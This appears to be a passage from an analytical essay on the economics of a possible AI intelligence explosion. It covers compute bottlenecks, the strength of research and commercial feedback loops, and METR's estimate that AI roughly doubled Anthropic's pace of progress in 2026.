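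The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into final training runs suggests a very different ratio. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were constant, because it would not affect the estimated response to prices. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, especially the second, because the assumption forces the number of frontier experiments to stay constant.

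Calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, slightly below one. With α at 0.5, that implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's speed, which would barely limit the early part of an explosion. The second estimate stayed close to or below zero in every check.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. For instance, a developer could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

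### Why the bottleneck may be weaker

Forethought gives several reasons to think compute will limit AI research less than economists' estimates suggest. Many of those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while AIs doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers cited by Forethought, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. None of them has seen this happen, and even brilliant researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, but better judgement about which experiments to run saves compute.

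Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually invent ways of working that suit their new mix of labour and capital. This might take human organisations decades, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. But the AI researchers might need large experiments to find out which methods work.

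Forethought's best argument is that research needs experiments rather than chips as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same hardware. Software progress then increases both inputs and raises the ceiling. A sceptic can reply that the most useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. If a developer uses its efficiency gains to make its largest models more capable, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same.

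Forethought answers that training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments at the end of the decade than at the start. Yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the extreme view that extra researchers are useless without more of these experiments. But the number of researchers was also growing quickly, so we can't infer from this how much a thousandfold increase in labour would achieve.

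Small experiments could also replace large ones if their results carry over. According to Forethought's earlier report on automating AI research, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. However, many past improvements only helped at large scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale.

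Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, capability on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop improving, however good the algorithms became. But researchers may have found so many algorithms that need scale because growing compute made them worth looking for. With a fixed stock, AI researchers might look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

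In Forethought's analysis, Davidson also asks how fast progress would be if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today. They could fix bugs before running anything, stop unpromising experiments early and optimise every part of the process. He finds a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible, and has some doubt about anything below 30 times. On that basis he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and zero. These judgements are mostly intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

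Some ways of improving AI, such as writing better tools around a model or fine-tuning it (giving it a little extra training for particular tasks), also need few large experiments. Forethought argues that only one such route has to work. But each may soon stop producing gains. For example, optimising software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents' gains on one optimisation task levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

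Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite the bottleneck. He expects a ρ between −0.2 and zero to make little difference in the early stages. That seems right for a tenfold increase in labour, but with a thousandfold increase, research is already three times slower at −0.2 than at zero.

### When the research loop sustains itself

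Even without a compute bottleneck, progress accelerates by itself only if the research loop is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong it has to be. They consider two effects of better algorithms on the search for further improvements. Existing algorithms can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with research. The acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly amount of improvement by more than 1%, with human labour and chips fixed. In terms of elasticities:

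(discovery with respect to algorithms) + (discovery with respect to capability) × (capability with respect to algorithms) > 1

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three numbers whose product has to exceed one. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the researchers set the return at one. The second is the response of capability to better algorithms. It is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. The third is the gain in research effort from each extra point, which therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

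The threshold is based on past progress, when research effort had to triple each year for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling. For AI to replace that growth in effort, the seven points gained from one tripling of efficiency must roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

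The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, the company's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which would give the loop a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The true effect on research effort would probably be smaller still, because labour is only one of its inputs.

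The 15% threshold is also uncertain. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research may be lower and the threshold higher.

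The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the gain from each point is probably rising as AI takes over more of the research. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that the loop had become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about later models. It also leaves out the commercial loop, which would add to the feedback.

### How much progress could fit into a year

The loop would be stronger if AI could do all of the research, because any gain in software would then increase the whole research workforce. Forethought's earlier report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes this case using r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In this case, progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one.

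Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 for computer chess. After allowing for gains that these measurements miss, Eth and Davidson guessed that r for AI software was between 1 and 4. But compute was growing throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips.

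Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to correct for this by adjusting the image recognition estimate one step at a time.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image recognition models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
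| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy gains at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Returns fall before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

The two adjustments for fixed hardware reduce r from 4 to 1.7, so more than half of the apparent return to research depends on the stock of chips continuing to grow. These adjustments are rough. The drop from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two studies of image recognition, which found that efficiency doubled every 9 months and every 16 months. The final value of 1.2 is only slightly above one, and Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

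They then held the stock of chips fixed and simulated what happens after AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. They assumed that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They also assumed that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits.

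In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. For progress within four months, the figures were about 40% for at least three years and 10% for at least ten. A year of progress here means what better software and extra compute together have recently achieved in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

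Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its most important assumption for the value of chips is that σ equals one, which means research speed has no ceiling. To fit three years of progress into one, software must improve at six times its recent speed on average. The manufacturing estimate would rule this out, because it would put the ceiling slightly below six. With ρ at −0.2, research could reach six times today's speed with about 100 times today's labour. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require 20 times today's speed and about 100,000 times today's labour. A moderate bottleneck could therefore allow three years of progress in one while making ten years in one much harder.

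The simulations also assume that nobody pauses the work to check that new systems are safe or to understand what they have discovered. Such pauses would slow progress, while any new chips that arrived during the year would add to it.

### AI researchers must become cheaper as well as better

Many models of AI research assume that enough copies of a weak researcher can substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, at AI research. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

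A self-sustaining acceleration needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that only humans can do hold back research. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the developer has to spread the same computing power across all of them. The return to each is the number of times it relaxes the corresponding limit on research by a factor of two when cumulative research input doubles, and both returns have to be above one.

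Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and counts only the gains that came from software. His central estimate of the return to research is 3.45 for capability, well above one, but only 1.07 for efficiency. A return of 1.07 means that doubling research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling has to make AI at least twice as efficient.

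Both estimates have wide ranges that include values below one. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered and often weak evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, which is a firmer result. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and this uncertainty affects the outcome more than all the others combined.

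The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute for their experiments. If experiments are also a bottleneck, progress could slow down even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. The model also assumes that humans always do some of the tasks, so it doesn't cover the fully automated research that Davidson and Houlden simulate.

In Tadepalli's model, the amount of AI labour is efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, so doubling either one doubles the labour. At his central estimate, efficiency doubles about every nine months. The 23% more compute that a developer might get from $50 billion would therefore add as much AI labour as less than three months of ordinary efficiency gains. If an explosion made efficiency improve ten times faster, the same gain would take about eight days and would come before most of the new chips had arrived.

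## How much of the acceleration measured in 2026 came from AI, and how much from compute?

Models of the research loop depend on guesses about how much AI helps researchers. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure how much faster progress had become at Anthropic, a leading developer, by working inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks there, and METR published the findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

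METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

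### Roughly twice as fast

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR thought the true figure could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

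An unusually slow baseline would also exaggerate the acceleration, but progress across the industry as a whole was fast during the baseline period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, a month after METR's baseline starts.

METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

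Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that they include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

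METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and in particular no significant shortage of compute for experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted this analysis too. However, one researcher at Anthropic described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", so more chips may be worth more than METR's finding suggests.

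### From eight times the code to 1.5 times the progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated what that might mean for research productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a simple model where research output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5 implies that they become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most. If AI also uses more lines to do the same job, the figure could be nearer two.

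Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, suggests this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

This is the production function from the discussion of compute bottlenecks, with the elasticity of substitution set to one, so research speed has no ceiling. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. Labour here means how much faster the whole staff works, including in meetings and while thinking. Doubling everybody's speed speeds up research more than doubling the number of employees, because larger teams need more coordination.

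Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, and more productive researchers don't make the chips for those runs arrive any sooner. The gain from writing eight times as much code therefore shrinks at each step between the code and overall AI progress.

| What is measured | Multiple of the earlier rate | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
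| Code per engineer | 8 | Anthropic's figure |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 | 8^0.5 |
| Software progress | 1.8 | 2.8^0.55 |
| Overall AI progress | 1.5 | ⅔ × 1.8 + ⅓ |

The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt thinks the labour exponent could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. If researchers were four times as productive, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast at the low end and 2.1 times as fast at the high end.

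People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a METR study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Later models clearly help more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. That is a large improvement between models, but the task suits AI well. Even if the gain applied to all of a company's work, Greenblatt's formula would imply only about 25% faster overall progress.

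The same steps work backwards from METR's estimate. For overall progress to double, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, which under Greenblatt's formula means researchers have to be about 5.3 times as productive. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight and gets a range of four to nine times. The figure might now be around ten, because a company that finds ideas faster also runs out of easy ones sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times in their own work.

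These figures differ greatly from Kwa's 2.5. Some of the difference may reflect real improvement, since Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026 and allowed for no help outside coding. But the backwards calculation also assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before.

### Why more productive researchers need more chips

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this assumption is probably wrong. He starts from Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and each hour of experiments becomes more valuable. The company should then buy more compute, or take some from other uses, until another chip-hour is no longer worth its cost. If chip prices haven't changed, this happens when experimental compute is also K times what it would have been on its earlier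 path.

Software progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K times as fast. Labour supplies 55% of that growth and compute 45%, measured by the exponents. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%:

- AI's direct contribution is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.
- Extra experimental compute contributes 0.45 × 80%, or 36%.
- The other 20% stays with the factors that METR did not attribute to AI.

METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from compute, because Anthropic could have kept training compute growing at its old rate while greatly increasing the compute for experiments.

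Suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive and the company also increased its experimental compute 2.5-fold. Software would improve 2.5 times as fast and overall progress would double. Without the extra compute, software would improve only 1.7 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast. So the productivity gain Kwa estimated for the spring would be enough to produce the acceleration that METR found, but only if compute grew as well. The close match is partly luck, because both estimates are rough and Kwa's baseline is earlier than METR's, but it makes Tadepalli's explanation more plausible.

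Unlike Tadepalli, METR may have been estimating what would have happened without AI. Anthropic would then have had no reason to buy the extra compute, so it makes sense to credit AI with everything that followed. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli himself offers this as a charitable reading of the 80%. But somebody deciding whether to buy chips needs to know what would have happened with AI but without the extra compute, and Tadepalli's split is more useful for that.

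Even the 44% depends on chips, since AI agents run on inference compute. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference rose a hundredfold, which suggests how quickly this demand can grow. Greenblatt's formula counts the agents' work as labour, so Tadepalli's 36% excludes the compute used to run them.

### If extra compute gets dearer

Tadepalli's 55–45 split assumes that a company can keep adding compute at the same unit cost. But the company may have to outbid other buyers or take chips away from paying customers. The more steeply the cost rises, the less compute the company adds, and the larger the share of the acceleration that comes directly from AI.

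To test this, let the cost of one more chip-hour rise by η percent whenever experimental compute rises by 1%. A company that buys until cost equals benefit will then increase its compute by K^(0.55/(0.55 + η)). AI's share of the growth that it and compute produce together is (0.55 + η)/(1 + η). Applied to METR's 80%, this gives:

| Cost of an extra chip-hour after compute doubles | Direct contribution of AI | Contribution of extra compute |
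|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44% | 36% |
| 30% higher | 54% | 26% |
| Twice as high | 62% | 18% |
| Four times as high | 68% | 12% |

Barlark reports that in Tadepalli's own version of this test, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI to get 80% of the credit it shares with compute. GPU rental prices rose by only about 30% in early 2026, though they are an imperfect guide. They don't include the sales a company loses when it moves chips from customers to research, and Anthropic was also paying a premium for compute at short notice.

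Anthropic may also have adjusted its compute too slowly. For AI to account for the same 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal increase in compute after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading developers didn't constantly reconsider how they divide their compute. That expectation is reasonable for chips a company already has, but building data centres takes years, and Anthropic also had customers to serve.

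Compute may deserve more of the credit for two other reasons. First, labour and compute may replace each other less easily than in Greenblatt's formula. AI's share of the joint credit would then stay below 75% even if the cost quadrupled with each doubling. Second, Epoch AI's estimates suggest that developers spend more on research compute than on staff. If they divide their budgets according to what each input contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55.

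The main weakness here is that Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from what a sensible company would have done. Anthropic has not published how much compute it uses for experiments. METR saw private data and still credited AI with 80%, but outsiders can't tell whether it separated the effect of AI from the effect of the compute bought to keep up with AI. It seems a fair guess that extra compute contributed a fifth to a third of the acceleration, with a good chance that the share is lower.

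### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

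Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded much less cautious in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, calling AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Things may have changed since October, or AI may have helped with particular models without yet changing the long-run trend. The October account uses a measured index, so it is better evidence about the pace of progress than a remark in an interview, but no outside assessor has checked either one.

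Anthropic's public statements should be read with the same care. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

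Whether the acceleration came from AI or compute also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Crossing it requires the pace of progress to double, plausibly because of AI rather than faster growth in compute. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Google's steady index and METR's estimate of 1.4 across all developers are reasons to doubt that the whole industry had doubled its pace by then.

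### What an extra dollar of research compute buys

A leading developer might get 23% more compute from $50 billion in a year. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, that would speed up software progress by about 10% if all the new chips went to experiments. His other plausible exponents give between 6% and 16%.

METR's finding that experiments face no significant bottleneck is compatible with these gains. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can avoid a shortage by continuing to add compute, which costs money. METR asked whether a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration, and a company far from that point can still speed up its research with more chips.

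The value of another chip-hour also depends on how much research labour is available to use it. In Greenblatt's formula, this value is proportional to (labour/compute)^0.55. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and compute stays the same, an extra chip-hour of experiments produces about 1.7 times as much progress as before. Once the company has 2.5 times the compute, that gain returns to its original level. An extra dollar of compute is therefore worth most after AI improves and before the chips to match it arrive.

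Developers have time to close that gap in a slow takeoff, but in a fast explosion AI could improve again before the first new chips were running, and the gap would widen. With ten times the research labour and no additional compute, an extra chip-hour would produce about 3.5 times as much progress as it would have at the start. Developers would be willing to pay far more for chips, so much of the gain would go to whoever already owned them.

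## How does a slower takeoff paid for by sales work?

In a slower takeoff, a developer short of chips has time to earn the money for more. A better model brings in revenue, revenue attracts investors, their money buys chips, and the chips are used to train a better model. Anthropic's recent history shows how long one round of this commercial loop takes.

### Once around the loop

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $9 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents became good enough around then for demand to explode. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that in April Anthropic signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. In May it leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX. If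 those chips took two months to come online and a new model took three months to train on them, the model could have been ready by the autumn, roughly a year after Opus 4.5.

A round takes longer if the chips need new buildings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the money behind a $50 billion American building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Anthropic couldn't have paid for this out of sales, so it promised years of lease payments, and lenders put up the money against those promises. They committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs (Google's AI chips) and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. The lenders pay for the chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and they expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. That would leave about $10 billion of equipment still to arrive more than a year and a half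 after the announcement.

Much of this borrowing took place before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Lenders can act on the revenue they expect, so one step of the loop can start before the previous one finishes.

Sales now cover a much larger share of Anthropic's costs. In December 2025, its optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from The Information. Sales would have covered less than half of those costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on almost $17 billion of revenue, so sales covered about 97% of its costs. The two measures of loss differ, but by far too little to explain the change. Customers now pay for most of the compute Anthropic is using, but lenders and suppliers still pay in advance for much of what it will use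 next.

### What sales provide besides money

A record of sales makes it easier to borrow. Lenders had seen Anthropic grow quickly but hadn't seen it pay its bills through a bad year, so the chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most of their losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt with this protection but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it, though partly because that debt is repaid last. Epoch AI expects later deals to be larger and cheaper if the first ones go well.

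That was in August, and new borrowing for AI projects had dropped sharply by September. A loss of investor confidence can also make the effects of a disappointing year of sales worse. OpenAI's 2025 deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied spending of roughly $1.3 trillion within a decade, and OpenAI presumably meant to pay for some of this with revenue or with debt raised against that revenue. Epoch AI argued that if revenue fell short, OpenAI would probably have to scale back its building plans, and companies that had bet on its growth could struggle to repay their own debts. Weak sales would then lead to fewer chips and a weaker next model.

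Customers also provide information. They try models on work the developer would never have thought of, and their complaints and cancellations show where the models fail. If customers allow it, the developer can train on records of this work. Cunningham and colleagues include data in the commercial loop because higher output generates more high-quality data, which makes AI more capable and raises output again. How much this matters is uncertain, because research they cite finds that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of existing data.

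Usage data probably matters least for AI research. A developer's own staff use its models all day, and a computer can often check whether a code change has helped. The developer has much less experience with hospital administration or freight, and would learn a lot more about these from paying customers.

### Adding the two loops together

The available evidence suggested that by mid-2026 the research loop wasn't strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. But sales also contribute, and Cunningham and colleagues use eight elasticities to derive a condition that covers both the research and sales loops. The letters and values in this table are only illustrative.

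| | A 1% increase in this... | ...changes this | By (made up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Efficiency of existing algorithms | Yearly algorithmic improvement | 0% |
| c | AI capability | Yearly algorithmic improvement | 1.2% |
| k | Efficiency of existing algorithms | AI capability | 0.5% |
| y | AI capability | Revenue | 0.8% |
| t | Training compute | AI capability | 0.5% |
| d | Data | AI capability | 0.1% |
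| e | Compute for experiments | Yearly algorithmic improvement | 0.3% |
| i | Compute for running AI researchers | Yearly algorithmic improvement | 0.1% |

Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

c × k/(1 − a) + y × (t + d) + k × y × (e + i)/(1 − a) > 1

The first term, 0.6 with these values, is the research loop. The middle term, 0.48, is the part of the commercial loop that needs no new algorithms. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for training compute and data that make it more capable still. The last term, 0.16, covers revenue the company spends on research, by buying chips for experiments and for AI researchers.

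The research loop's 0.6 is too weak to sustain acceleration, and so is the commercial loop's 0.64. Together they make 1.24, which is enough.

To see why, suppose that algorithms become 1% more efficient while the company's data and its stock of each kind of compute grow by 0.55%. Capability rises by about 0.83% and revenue by about 0.66%. If the company reinvests the same share of its revenue, its yearly purchases of compute also rise by 0.66%, which is more than the 0.55% by which the stock grew. Yearly algorithmic improvement rises by about 1.2%, more than the 1% gain in algorithms. So the compute stock and algorithmic efficiency both grow at a faster percentage rate than before. With the research loop alone, the same 1% gain in algorithms would raise yearly improvement by only 0.6%, and progress would gradually slow.

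Dividing by 1 − a accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If a were −1 instead of zero, the two terms that involve research would halve, the total would fall to 0.86, and progress would no longer keep accelerating. The result also depends on how much revenue rises as the AI improves. If a 1% gain in capability raised revenue by 0.5% instead of 0.8%, the total would be exactly one, the threshold for continued acceleration. A developer could fall below that threshold if its AI became much better at research but hardly more useful to customers.

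The formula assumes that prices don't change as a company buys more chips, which is plausible for one company but not for all companies at once. The formula also assumes that a and the middle term are both below one, because otherwise one of the loops alone would be enough for the acceleration.

The condition's most important omission for the value of money is lead times. It shows whether progress eventually speeds up, but not whether this takes one year or thirty. If an explosion is too short for new chips to arrive, the two terms that depend on sales contribute very little, and the developer in this example is left with a research loop of 0.6 and a burst of progress that fades. If its purchases had several years to arrive, the same developer could keep accelerating.

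Nobody has good estimates of the total. Adding the commercial loop means measuring five more elasticities, including the response of revenue to capability.

### Davidson's model of a takeoff with rising investment

Davidson's 2023 model, which he built for the funder Open Philanthropy, is an early formal account of such a takeoff. It follows the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

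Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The length of the takeoff then depends on how quickly developers can increase effective compute by that much.

| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple version, with rising investment but no help from AI | 8 years |
| More detailed version, still with no help from AI | 12 years |
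| Detailed version in which AI also automates research and other work | 5 years |
| Median after allowing for uncertainty about the inputs | 3 years |

In the simple version, effective compute at first grows about fivefold a year, partly because developers put a growing fraction of the world's AI chips into the largest training run. Once that fraction can't rise further, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year. AI's contribution more than halves the length of the takeoff, from 12 years to 5, but some of that contribution comes from automation raising economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

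In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, also from 2023, Davidson expected investment to rise because AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks might add around $10 trillion a year to world output. That was far more than the world then spent on research each year, which was roughly $100 billion for hardware and $20 billion for AI software. He adds that the extra money might not speed up progress for a while, because new researchers can take years to become useful, doubling their number less than doubles progress, and chip production is very hard to expand.

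Investment is central even to Davidson's fastest scenarios, which last less than a year, because a developer can quickly move a larger fraction of existing chips into one training run. This works best when the fraction starts small. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was already using 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation, so taking over every other AI chip in the world would have multiplied its compute by at most ten.

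Davidson and colleagues published a more general analysis in 2026. It covers a network of research fields, such as software and chip design, in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The three-term condition applies this result to AI.

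In the simplest simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity (the point where the equations give infinity) within six years. So little automation outside software can be enough because modest feedback loops add up. Six years is long enough for several rounds of data centre construction and perhaps one generation of chip factories. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, which is a large assumption.

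### How fast revenue and compute spending are growing

You and Bye combine the annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which removes the effect of one company taking customers from the other.

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
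| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |

Of the $105 billion, Anthropic reportedly had about $65 billion and OpenAI a little over $40 billion. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because when a customer buys access through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

Spending on compute is rising at a similar pace, fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

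In 2025 OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from about $13 billion that year to $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI found no American company that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue in three years. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose most of the way from $10 billion to $100 billion in the first seven months of 2026.

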